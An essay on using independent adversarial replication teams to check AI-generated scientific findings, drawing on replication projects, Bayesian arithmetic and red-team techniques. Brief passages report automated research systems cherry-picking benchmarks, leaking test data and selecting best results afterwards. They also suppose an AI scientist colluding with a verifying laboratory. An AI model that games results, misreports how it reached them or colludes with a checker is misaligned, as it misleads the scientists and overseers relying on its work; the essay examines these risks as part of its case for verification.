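# Independent adversarial replication teams for checking AI-generated scientific findings

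## What adversarial replication teams are and why they are proposed for AI findings

An adversarial replication team is a group of specialists who are paid to reproduce a scientific finding or find flaws in it, and who have no stake in the finding being right. Social scientists have run similar projects on human research since the 2010s, usually one at a time. Interest has grown because AI systems now produce findings faster than scientists can check them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in mathematics, most of them full solutions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000.

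An AI-generated finding is a scientific claim whose main argument, analysis or hypothesis came from an AI system. People may still have chosen the question, run the experiment or written the paper.

### Four ways to test a finding

In a hypothetical study, an AI system goes through the records of 2,000 hip-surgery patients at one hospital and reports that those who walked within a day of the operation went home 1.5 days sooner than the rest.

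Reproduction means rerunning the original code on the original data to see whether the 1.5-day gap appears again. If it does, the team knows only that the number follows from those records and that program. A robustness check uses the same records but makes other defensible choices in the analysis, such as leaving out patients who moved to another ward or adjusting for age differently. If the gap then shrinks to a few hours, the analyst's choices explained more of the finding than walking did. Replication means testing the same claim with new data or a new experiment, such as the records of a second hospital.

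The finding could pass all of these tests and still be false. Nurses at both hospitals probably get the fittest patients out of bed first, so early walkers would go home sooner even if walking did nothing. A red team, a group assigned to argue against a conclusion or find its weaknesses, would look for this kind of problem. It would ask how fit the patients were before surgery, and might want a trial that randomly assigns who walks early. An adversarial replication team both reruns the work and argues against the conclusion.

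### Proofs, data analyses and laboratory results

How much work a check takes depends on what the AI system produced. If it produced a formal proof, a computer can do most of the checking. Lean, for example, is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so that a computer can check each step. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes the cost of verifying candidate solutions in mathematics as negligible. People still have to check the formal statement, which is the theorem as written in Lean, because a flawless proof can prove something slightly different from the theorem that the company announced. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues reported that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof and that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. For the remaining 200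 or so results, mathematicians need to read the whole argument.

To check a data analysis, a team needs the data, the code and a record of everything the AI system tried. The record matters because a system can run thousands of analyses overnight and report only the one that worked. In the hospital example, a gap of 1.5 days means much less if the system also looked at 300 other habits and outcomes. Developers often leave this material out. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems for automated research, most of them in computing. Of these, 20 (83%) came with their code, but only 9 (38%) came with the execution logs or the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's chance choices) that a team needs to repeat a run. The sample is small, but a team that starts with code alone will often fail to reproduce the result, before it gets to any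 harder question.

Laboratory results are the most expensive to check. Zitnik calls each biomedical test slow, costly and only partly informative. When a repeat experiment fails, the claim may be false, or the second laboratory may have used a bad batch of cells. Measurements can also be wrong. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, made dozens of inorganic compounds, and Ding and colleagues recount that later scrutiny focused on whether it had identified them correctly. Cory-Wright points out in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that medical claims may need a clinical trial, and the walking study makes such a claim.

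### How a team differs from peer review

In peer review, a journal sends a manuscript to a few specialists, who read it, usually unpaid, and advise on whether to publish it. An adversarial replication team is paid, has weeks or months to work, and gets access to data, code and logs. Its funder expects it to search seriously for failures and report where it looked, whereas a referee can simply report finding nothing wrong.

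Access to the underlying work matters more when the author is an AI system. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, cites a study that found four faults in two automated research systems: favourable choice of benchmarks, leakage of test data into training, misuse of metrics, and picking the best result after the fact. Readers of the finished papers could easily miss all four, and detecting them required the logs and code. Mo adds that scientists trust a human author's account partly because they can ask follow-up questions and because bad answers damage the author's reputation. An AI system has no reputation to lose, and its explanation may not match how it reached the result.

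Sometimes no human can answer the questions either. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by nine mathematicians in the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), warns of arguments that the people who prompted the AI can neither understand nor verify.

Checkers face a similar danger. A mathematician who lets an AI system summarise every proof may, after some years, lose the ability to tell a good proof from a plausible one. Mo reasons that if people cannot trust AI-generated science without a check, they cannot trust an AI system's check without a further one. So the chain of checks has to end in human judgment, which is a poor safeguard if the humans learned it from the AI systems whose work they are checking. A team therefore needs unassisted expertise, the ability to judge work in a field without the help of an AI system. Harvard CMSA's *Report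 of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), written after a meeting of 32 mathematicians, recommends keeping room for contributions that do not depend on AI tools. It also holds that authors remain responsible for their claims even if they use formal or AI-based checking. These are professional judgments and are not based on measurements of lost skill.

### The verification-gap argument

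The verification gap is the difference between how many findings people and AI systems produce and how many anyone can check. Mo argues that this gap is already wide and that autonomous AI systems will widen it further. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found that the length of task an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled every seven months, and every four months in 2024–2025. Assuming that this doubling continues and that human checking capacity stays constant, Mo concludes that the gap could grow by a factor of roughly 250 to 30,000 within five years.

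The arithmetic is nearly right. Over sixty months, a doubling time of four months gives 15 doublings, which multiply the starting value by 32,768. A doubling time of seven months gives 8.57 doublings, which multiply it by about 380; Mo gets 250 by rounding down to eight doublings. A three-month difference in doubling time therefore changes the result by a factor of 86, so the estimate is fragile even if its premises are right.

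I doubt that they are, for a simple reason: the length of a task is not a count of findings.

METR's time horizon is the time a human expert would need for a task that the AI system completes successfully half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems counts as doing a one-hour task 1,000 times. A large number of findings looks much more like those 1,000 problems than like one long task. OpenAI could double its 372 results by posing more problems and paying for more computing, without changing the time horizon. And a longer horizon might lead laboratories to attempt fewer, bigger projects.

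Applying the factors to an actual horizon shows the mismatch. In January 2026, one of the original study's main authors at METR (2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with wide error bars. Multiplying that by 380 gives eleven months of full-time human work, and multiplying it by 32,768 gives almost 80 years. Both results are lengths of a single project. A year-long project is probably harder to check than an afternoon's, so the horizon is relevant to the gap, but no fixed ratio links the two. The same author warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation.

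The measurements have also become less reliable. METR calls its figures above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that these capabilities are getting harder to measure as they improve. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates with figures from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times the horizon on OpenAI's own work and 41 times the horizon on Google's.

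Mo also assumes that checking capacity stays constant. This does not hold for formal proofs, because Lean's checker is an ordinary program that anyone can run as often as they like. The worry about AI systems checking AI systems does not apply to Lean's checker either, since it is not an AI system. Constant capacity is a more plausible assumption for laboratory work, where each check takes up bench space and a skilled person's time.

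The direction of the argument still holds. Scientists publish more than 10 million studies and other works a year, according to The New York Times (2026), while the Many Labs project in psychology completed fewer than 30 replications over several years, according to Brodeur and Barbarioli's *The Replication Engine*. AI systems add to a backlog that was already too large to clear. But Mo's extrapolation does not provide a usable growth rate, because that would require counting findings and outside checks in each field.

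### Published calls for such teams

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) makes the most direct call for adversarial replication. It proposes making this, along with red teams and stress tests by several groups, the default for safety claims about AI, and rewarding independent verification bodies at least as much as original discovery. One proposed rule would require researchers to commission at least one independent, "hostile" replication of any major safety claim. Others should treat a result as provisional until it has survived such a replication.

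The argument for these teams is that a false assurance that an AI system is safe could do irreversible harm, so a good average record is not enough. This applies to AI safety research whether people or AI systems produced it, but to AI-generated findings in general only where a mistake would do serious harm. Navaie's scheme similarly requires little more than clear labels and a list of uncertainties for exploratory work, and sets the strictest requirements for claims that justify releasing a system or setting policy.

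Navaie also coded ten alignment papers as a pilot and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. With only ten papers, the true rate of such citations could still be as high as 28%. A paper can also hardly cite a replication done after its publication, so the pilot shows that researchers publish before anyone outside has tested the claim, but not how often someone tests it later.

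Other proposals focus on money and credit. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a market that would withhold an AI scientist's payment until an independent laboratory had reproduced the experiment, and warns that the AI scientist and the laboratory might collude to split the money. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) asks institutions to count replications and negative results as first-class contributions.

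### What exists at the end of 2026

No publicly known organisation keeps a standing, paid, outside team to try to refute AI-generated findings across the sciences, but several bodies do part of the job. The nearest in mathematics is AGMAI, which formed in September 2026 after OpenAI approached some of its members about an advisory board and they set up an independent group instead. It advises AI companies on how to release results but has no power over their decisions. *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026) says that members are unpaid and accept no limits on their public statements except confidentiality. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* describes the group as a guide to reviewing and communicating results, not as a team that tries to find errors in proofs. Separate expert committees examined particular results in late 2026. *ProofForum* (Trombetti,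 2026) offers an open website where mathematicians can discuss, correct and eventually validate AI-generated work.

Replication systems for ordinary social science are older. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) cites the American Economic Association, which requires authors to supply replication packages, and the Institute for Replication, which organises large-scale human replication. The Center for Open Science is testing how well language models handle reproduction, robustness checks and replication. Lab Manager's *ARPA-H Launches AI-Enabled Ecosystem to Address the Replication Crisis* describes a US health agency's plan for a network of laboratories that run standard protocols, mainly to supply data for better models. Meng and Pfister (2026) introduced Google's automated audit for AI-generated papers in *Science One Framework*, but Google also builds the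 kind of system being audited.

### The objection that ordinary science is enough

Science has always relied on rivals and later users to find mistakes, and some recent cases suggest they still do so quickly. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI-powered biology laboratory had made its first discovery. According to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), 950 AI agents had worked for 21 hours and flagged a repeating pattern around a known enzyme. By the weekend, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen had said his team found the pattern first. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) also covered the dispute. Three proofs in OpenAI's release were withdrawn and 14 repaired within four days. An older precedent is the 1976 computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, which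 no mathematician could inspect by hand. Data & Society (2025), drawing on the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, credits independent replications with helping to build trust in that proof.

These cases are weaker evidence than they seem. Mestre and other biologists disputed who found the pattern first and how much it mattered, but in the reported dispute no one reran the analysis. The dispute also depended on a scientist who happened to be working on the same enzyme, and few of OpenAI's 372 results will have such a reader.

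Mo answers the objection by arguing that checking capacity, more than incentive, is the bottleneck. Incentives seem to matter too. The Institute for Progress describes a collective-action problem in which no single publisher will build a verification system that would benefit everyone. Rivals also have reasons to challenge famous claims and ignore dull ones.

People who later use a finding notice an error when something fails. An engineer who builds on a wrong measurement may soon have a device that does not work. But if a hospital changed its ward routine because of the walking study, its patients would go home much as before, and the staff would have no particular reason to suspect the study.

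## How replication projects repeat a study, and what they have found

A team testing the walking study at a second hospital would have to make most of its decisions before looking at any records there. Researchers have worked out a routine for this since the early 2010s, and the organisers of two large projects have described it in detail. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology repeated laboratory experiments between 2013 and 2020. SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) covered the social and behavioural sciences. It began in 2019 with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA, and its main papers came out in April 2026.

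### Choosing the claim

A paper usually makes many claims, so the team first picks one that a new study could contradict. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, done for SCORE, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) started from 3,900 randomly sampled papers and made 1,500 of them eligible for replication, in most cases with a single claim each. The papers that were replicated were not a random subset of these, because a replication went ahead only if some team had the skills, money and interest to do it. Teams started work on 198 papers and finished 164. Psychology papers made up 24% of the original sample but 35% of the finished replications, probably because many psychology experiments need little more than volunteers and a questionnaire.

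The cancer researchers chose the most cited and most widely read papers of 2010–2012, not a random sample, and selected experiments from each that supported its main conclusions. Each project's success rate therefore describes only the papers its teams chose and were able to test, and cannot be applied to AI-generated findings.

### Fixing the criterion in advance

Nosek and Errington (2017), in *Making sense of replications*, point out that it is hard to define the "same" result. Suppose the second hospital's records show a gap of 0.6 days, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 0.2 to 1.0. Early walkers again went home sooner, and chance is an unlikely explanation, so the replication succeeded by the most common criterion, a statistically significant result in the same direction. It failed by another criterion, which requires the original figure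 to lie inside the new interval, because the original 1.5 days is well outside. A team that chooses its criterion after seeing the data can therefore choose which verdict to report.

Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria for success to the SCORE replications, where applicable, and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate came from pooling the original data with the new data, which counts the original result as evidence for itself. The lowest came from the confidence-interval test, under which a replication also fails if it finds a much larger effect than the original. No criterion is generally accepted as the best.

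The remedy is preregistration, which means depositing the criterion and the analysis plan in a public registry before the work starts. In both projects, outside reviewers also examined the plan beforehand.

### Setting the sample size

Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. The cancer researchers aimed for at least 80% power to detect the effect in the original paper, and they needed the original data to calculate how many mice or cell cultures that required. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) report in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* that the necessary data were public for 4 of the 193 experiments they had planned to repeat. For 68% of the experiments, the original authors shared no data when asked, and the team sometimes had to estimate averages from the height of the bars in a published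 graph.

Published effects also tend to be too large, because journals prefer striking results and overestimates are more likely to reach significance. In SCORE, the median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. By the standard formula, a study needs about 165 people for a 90% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25, and about 1,050 for the same chance of detecting 0.10. A team that recruited 165 people based on the published figure would have a one-in-four chance of detecting the smaller effect.

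SCORE's teams used much larger samples than the original studies, with a median of 545 people compared with 206. Their median power to detect an effect of the published size was 99.6%, but with 545 people, the chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10 is about 65%.

### Consulting the original authors

None of the 193 cancer experiments had been published in enough detail to repeat. Errington and colleagues therefore sent draft protocols and questions to the original authors, who were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments and gave no help or did not answer for 32%.

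The original authors sometimes gave substantial help. For one study, of how the protein caveolin-1 affects the tissue around tumours, they identified the exact mouse strain, provided engineered tumour cells that no repository stocked, and shared their raw data. SCORE's organisers also invited an original author to review each replication plan. An author who has approved a plan can less easily reject it after an unwelcome result. For an AI-generated finding, there may be nobody who can give this kind of help.

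### Running the study and publishing the result

Once the cancer experiments began, 67% of the reviewed and approved protocols needed changes, and the teams could make only 41% of those changes. They completed 50 of the 193 experiments.

The last step is to publish the result, whatever it is, but the usual incentives discourage this. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, repeated an AI study and could not match its results. According to The New York Times, a journal rejected her paper because it lacked novelty. Companies have other reasons not to publish. The drug makers Bayer and Amgen reported that only 25% and 11%, respectively, of the promising findings they had tried to repeat held up, but they disclosed very little about which studies had failed or how they had tested them.

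The cancer researchers dealt with this by having the journal *eLife* accept their plans before the experiments began. The journal also told the referees of the finished papers to ignore whether the replication had succeeded. It still rejected one of the 18 finished studies, which the team posted as a preprint. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* describes the team's incomplete work on 11 papers, including four on which laboratories had started work and stopped without any result.

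### Psychology and cancer biology

In an early large project, published in 2015, the psychologist Brian Nosek and colleagues repeated 100 psychology papers and, according to The New York Times, matched the original results 39% of the time. The wider record in psychology is better, with 64% of 307 systematic replications giving a significant result in the original direction, and effects about two-thirds as large as the originals. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports these figures along with the results of the cancer project.

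The 50 completed cancer experiments came from 23 papers and tested 158 separate effects. For 97 of these, the original authors had claimed a positive result with numbers that a significance test could compare. In the replications, 42 of the 97 (43%) were significant in the same direction. Errington and colleagues would have expected about 87% if the original effect sizes had been correct. The median positive effect was 85% smaller than in the original experiments. Almost four in five positive effects were in the same direction as before, but half would be expected to match by chance alone.

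Findings of no effect replicated more often, with 11 of 15 again showing no effect. That comparison overstates their reliability, because a badly run experiment also tends to find no effect.

### SCORE's three tests

SCORE is the most useful of these projects for anyone designing a replication team, because its researchers ran reproductions, robustness checks and replications on samples from the same literature. Some figures in press coverage of the project are wrong.

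For *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues looked for the data behind 600 papers, and the original researchers supplied it for about a quarter. They called a result precisely reproduced if every statistic matched the published value, and approximately reproduced if every statistic was within 15% of it and every p-value within 0.05. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect.) For the walking study, a gap of about 1.3 to 1.7 days would be within 15%. In the published version, which covers 143 papers, 53.6% reproduced precisely and 73.5% at least approximately.

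Papers reproduced far more often when their authors had shared both data and code. Of these, 77% reproduced precisely and 91% at least approximately, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). When the team had to rebuild the dataset from public sources, 11% reproduced precisely and 38% at least approximately.

Just over a quarter of the 143 papers did not reproduce even approximately, and a fifth reproduced only approximately. The New York Times reported that 9% of the results from the 143 papers were completely different and another 14% only roughly the same, but those percentages apply only to the papers with both data and code, which numbered about 83 in the accepted manuscript.

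For the robustness checks in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel and colleagues (2026) took one claim from each of 100 studies and gave each claim, with the original data, to at least five analysts. The analysts worked separately, chose their own methods and reported one main result each, for a total of 504 reanalyses. Aczel and colleagues compared effects using Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between groups in standard deviations.

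| Agreement with the original study | Share of reanalyses that agreed | Share of studies in which every reanalysis agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Effect within 0.05 | 34% | 5% |
| Effect within 0.20 | 57% | 23% |
| Same conclusion | 74% | 34% |

The New York Times reported that all five teams got roughly the same result as the original in 57% of cases, and precisely the same result in one-third. Both numbers belong in the middle column. The correct figures for whole studies are 23% and 5%, so the findings depended on the analyst much more than the newspaper's readers would have thought.

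One analyst who checks a published claim will agree with its conclusion about three times in four, but five analysts will all agree with it only about one time in three. A single friendly robustness check is therefore weak evidence, which matters when deciding how many people a team needs. The walking study is observational, and fewer than a third of conclusions from observational data held up in every reanalysis. Conclusions from experiments did better.

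The press figure of about half is right for the replications. Tyner and colleagues found a significant result in the original direction for 49% of the 164 papers, no clear effect for another 40%, and a significant effect in the opposite direction for 10%. Success rates in the six disciplines ranged from 42.5% to 63.1%, but chance could easily produce that spread with so few papers in each. Some of the failures were also to be expected, because the project repeated only positive results, some of which will have been lucky.

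The Center for Open Science reports that the different measures of repeatability and credibility were only weakly related across the whole programme, so passing one of these tests is weak evidence of passing the others.

### The Institute for Replication

The economist Abel Brodeur of the University of Ottawa founded the Institute for Replication, a non-profit, in late 2021. It mostly reproduces and re-analyses existing data, which is much quicker than running new experiments. Klemin (2025), in *How the Institute for Replication is Making Social Science More Robust*, traces Brodeur's interest to his master's thesis on American smoking bans. Brodeur ran 1,000 regressions, 950 of which showed nothing, and noticed that published papers were reporting dramatic effects, often from the same data.

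Much of the institute's work starts at replication games, one-day events where researchers from the same subfield work in teams of about three to five. About three weeks beforehand, each team picks a paper from a short list and starts studying its data and code. After the event, the team writes a standard report. The institute sends the report to the original authors, mediates any disagreement, and publishes it with any reply. By late 2025, the institute had organised 80 games with more than 3,500 researchers.

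Brodeur and colleagues, in *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research*, report on the first 110 papers, which 12 leading journals published in 2022 and 2023. About 85% of the papers reproduced. In the robustness checks, 72% of the originally significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction, and the median effect was almost unchanged. These results are better than SCORE's, but the papers had an advantage because every journal in the sample requires authors to share data and code, and most employ an editor to check them. Brodeur and colleagues describe their reproduction rate as a possible upper bound.

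The teams found coding errors in about a quarter of the papers. Some papers included many duplicated observations or mislabelled who had received the treatment. Results with such an error can still reproduce perfectly, because the code makes the same mistake every time it runs. Someone has to read the code to find the error, and the teams spent an average of 13 working days on each paper.

Experience also seems to matter. Six groups of analysts examined the institute's results separately, and most found that more experienced reproducers reported lower robustness. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that the 72% would probably have been lower if every paper had had an equally expert team. Aczel and colleagues saw no such pattern in SCORE, where analysts rated their own expertise. But SCORE's analysts each produced the one analysis they thought best, while the institute's teams had the original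 code and could look for its weak points.

The institute tells its teams to test a result, not to try to break it. A critic can run 50 versions of an analysis and report only the three in which the effect disappears. This is the reverse of the temptation Brodeur described, which is to report only the versions in which an effect appears. An adversarial replication team would be more tempted to report selectively, because its funder pays it to look for faults. It should therefore preregister its robustness checks and report all of them, including those the finding passes.

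### What a verdict is worth

A replication's result is stronger evidence when the replication has more power. For example, if half of 2,000 claims are true, each claim starts with a 0.5 probability of being true. This roughly fits SCORE, where about half the papers replicated. In this example, each replication has 90% power and a 2.5% chance of a false positive, meaning a significant result in the predicted direction when there is no effect.

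Of the 1,000 true claims, 900 replicate and 100 fail. Of the 1,000 false claims, 25 replicate and 975 fail. A claim that replicates is therefore true with probability 900/925, or about 0.97. A claim that fails is true with probability 100/1,075, or about 0.09. In general, with starting belief *p*, power *w* and false-positive rate *a*, the two results are:

- after a success: *pw* / (*pw* + (1 − *p*)*a*)
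- after a failure: *p*(1 − *w*) / (*p*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*))

If power is only 50%, a successful replication still raises belief in the finding from 0.5 to about 0.95, but a failed one lowers it only to about 0.34. The team that recruited 165 people based on an inflated correlation had about 25% power. If its replication fails, belief falls only to about 0.43, so the team has spent its budget and learned almost nothing.

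The starting belief matters too. If an AI system picked the walking result from 300 habits and outcomes, 0.1 might be more reasonable than 0.5. One successful replication at 90% power would then raise the belief to 0.8, which is probably too low to justify changing a hospital's routine.

The arithmetic rests on a simplification, that every claimed effect is either real or absent. If that were so, at most 2.5% of replications would find a significant effect in the opposite direction. The actual share was 10% of papers in SCORE and 7% of the positive effects in the cancer project. Some of those claims may hold in one setting and reverse in another.

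### The experimenters' regress

The calculation also holds only if the team did the replication properly, which the original authors may dispute. In the 1980s Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, called this deadlock the experimenters' regress. People judge whether a replication was competent by whether it got the right result, but the replication was supposed to establish what the right result is. Collins's main example was the physicist Joseph Weber, who announced around 1970 that he had detected gravitational waves. Other laboratories built detectors and found none. Each side could blame the other's detectors, and the result from another detector could have been disputed in the same way.

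A similar dispute is under way over the age of a hunting camp at Monte Verde in Chile. Archaeologists had dated the camp to about 14,500 years ago, but in March 2026 an independent team dated it to between 4,200 and 8,200 years ago. The New York Times reports that the original researchers reject the new finding.

Errington and colleagues explain that when a replication fails, the original result may have been noise, or the claim may hold only under narrower conditions than first thought. The second laboratory may also have made a mistake. It can even be unclear what counts as the same experiment. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama as a stimulus. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which feature of Obama mattered to the original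 claim.

Agreeing on the method and the criterion in advance helps, because both sides must say what would count against them before they know the result. A laboratory can also start with a positive control, an experiment whose result everyone accepts. If a standard drug produces the usual response in the same cells, it is hard to accuse the laboratory of general incompetence. People can often settle disputes over data and code by looking at the same file. Brodeur and colleagues found that some disagreement between authors and reproducers remained for only 23% of papers.

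Using several independent teams makes failed replications more informative, since a bad batch of cells could well explain a failure in one laboratory but probably not in five. Several teams can also make up for low statistical power. If belief in a finding starts at 0.5, three failed replications with 50% power each lower it to about 0.12, close to the effect of one failed replication with high power. That holds only if the teams could not all have failed for the same reason. Teams that follow one protocol share any fault in it, so a funder should want some of them to design their own test. SCORE's researchers did this for 15 claims.

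Even so, the original authors can still blame a failed replication on a difference that nobody had thought important, and sometimes they will be right. Successful replications can also mislead. Even if many hospitals confirm that early walkers go home sooner, the reason could still be that those patients were fitter, so the figure of 0.97 applies to the gap and not to its cause.

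## How red teams attack a conclusion, and whether it helps

A red team working on the walking study could accept that early walkers go home 1.5 days sooner, but look for another explanation. Intelligence agencies, forecasters and psychologists use several techniques for this. Most are decades old, but few researchers have tested them on problems with a known answer, and the results so far are mixed.

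### Devil's advocacy

A group that uses devil's advocacy picks one member to argue against its preferred conclusion. The advocate studies the evidence and presents the strongest objections, and the group then keeps, changes or drops the conclusion. In the walking study, the advocate might argue that nurses get the fittest patients up first, even if the advocate doesn't believe it.

Assigned devil's advocates seem to help less than people who sincerely disagree. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups that had an assigned advocate with groups that had a sincere dissenter. Sincere dissent led the other members to produce more and better solutions. In related experiments by Nemeth and colleagues, people who had listened to a devil's advocate came up with more arguments for what they already believed. These were short laboratory discussions,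 and the researchers judged the ideas people produced, not whether a group reached the right answer.

An assigned devil's advocate is probably still better than no critic. In 1990, Charles Schwenk pooled earlier experiments and found that people made better decisions with a critique from a devil's advocate than with an expert's recommendation alone.

A replication team would therefore benefit from recruiting someone who actually doubts the finding, such as a rehabilitation doctor who has long suspected that fitness explains results like this one. But that doctor may want the finding to be wrong, which can give the team a stake in the result even if it has nothing to gain from the finding being right. The most famous red team in intelligence had this problem.

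### Competing analysis and Team B

In a competing analysis, a second team gets the same question and the same evidence as the first and works out its own answer. Someone then compares the two answers.

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn et al., 2018), 29 teams analysed the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ran from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds). The analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs and other analysts' ratings of their methods explained little of this spread. A funder with two conflicting answers therefore can't settle the matter by picking the analysis that looks better. Someone has to find where the teams' methods differ. In this study, the 29 teams used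 21 different sets of control variables.

The CIA's competing analysis of 1976 became much better known. A presidential advisory board suspected that the agency was underestimating the Soviet Union and pressed for an outside check. George H. W. Bush, then the CIA's director, let three panels of outsiders, together called Team B, see the classified data and write their own estimates. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the panel on Soviet intentions. Its members acknowledged in their report that the organisers had picked people with a darker view of the Soviet threat than the agency's.

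Pipes's panel concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking military superiority, and accused the CIA of assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. That criticism had some merit, but the panel's specific estimates were poor. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was 235, according to Anne Cahn's *Team B: The Trillion-Dollar Experiment* (1993). When the panel found no sign of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, it suggested that one might already be deployed, and it is hard to see what evidence could have counted against that.

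Team B also wanted the CIA to raise estimates that were already too high. In 1989 an internal CIA review found that the agency's estimates from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast the Soviet Union was modernising its strategic forces. A Senate committee concluded in 1978 that the panel's one-sided membership reduced the value of the exercise. The organisers could have added a second panel of people who thought the CIA too alarmist, and a funder checking a disputed AI-generated finding could likewise appoint teams with opposing views.

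The CIA's Red Cell has a looser task. George Tenet, then the agency's director, set it up just after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to think about what other analysts might be missing. Its small staff writes short memos, many of which work out the consequences of an unusual premise. In a February 2010 memo, which WikiLeaks published, the staff considered what would follow if other countries came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. Memos like this are hard to score afterwards because they describe a possibility without estimating how likely it is. The CIA has not published any measure of whether the memos improve its judgments.

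### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised this technique to stop analysts from settling on the first explanation that fits. The analyst lists the plausible explanations and the evidence, and marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. The preferred explanation is the one with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most evidence for it. The walking study might look like this if the team had also obtained two further results:

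| Evidence | Walking speeds recovery | Fitter patients walk first | Some wards encourage walking and also discharge early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early walkers go home 1.5 days sooner | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The gap remains among equally fit patients | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| The gap disappears within each ward | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |

The original finding fits all three explanations, so it is not evidence for any one over the others. The other two results rule out two of the three, leaving only the wards' discharge habits, but the true explanation might be one that nobody listed.

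Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested the technique on 50 British intelligence analysts, some of whom had just been trained in it, in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018). The analysts estimated the probability that a person belonged to each of four fictional tribes, using statistics from which the researchers could calculate the correct answer. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. By contrast, the researchers cut the average error by 61% when they adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then combined the analysts' answers.

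Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) reported that trained analysts did not follow all the steps, and found mixed evidence on whether the technique reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A puzzle with neat statistics also does not test what may be the technique's main benefit, making people think of other explanations. Still, intelligence agencies had taught it for years without good evidence that it worked.

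The evidence for structured techniques in general is not much better. Stephen Coulthart reviewed the research on 12 of them in 2017 and found very little credible work on several. In *Restructuring structured analytic techniques in intelligence* (2018), Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock point out that biases come in opposite pairs. A technique that corrects overconfidence can leave analysts underconfident, and few of the techniques include a way to detect this. Red teams have the same problem, because a team that can only lower people's belief in a finding helps only when they believed it too strongly.

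### Imagining the failure in advance

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has gone ahead and failed badly. Each member spends a few minutes writing down possible reasons, then the group reads them out and revises the plan. In the hospital example, the leader might say that every patient walked within a day of surgery but nobody went home sooner. Someone might remember that patients often wait for a social worker to arrange care at home, and the team could look for those delays in the records.

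Klein wrote in 2007 that imagining an event as having already happened makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for future outcomes. He cited a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, but that experiment measured the number and kind of reasons people gave, not whether the reasons were right. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 people to evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than an ordinary critique did, but the experiment could not show whether the lower confidence was more accurate. A premortem takes so little effort that it is still worth doing as a source of ideas for tests.

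### Forecasters who criticise each other

Forecasting tournaments provide better evidence because every question eventually gets an answer. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and others, took part in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The project randomly assigned volunteers to forecast alone or in online teams whose members could see each other's forecasts, share information and question each other's reasoning.

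Tetlock and Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals. The best forecasters from the first year joined elite teams in the second and became about 50% more accurate, though practice and skilled teammates may explain part of that gain.

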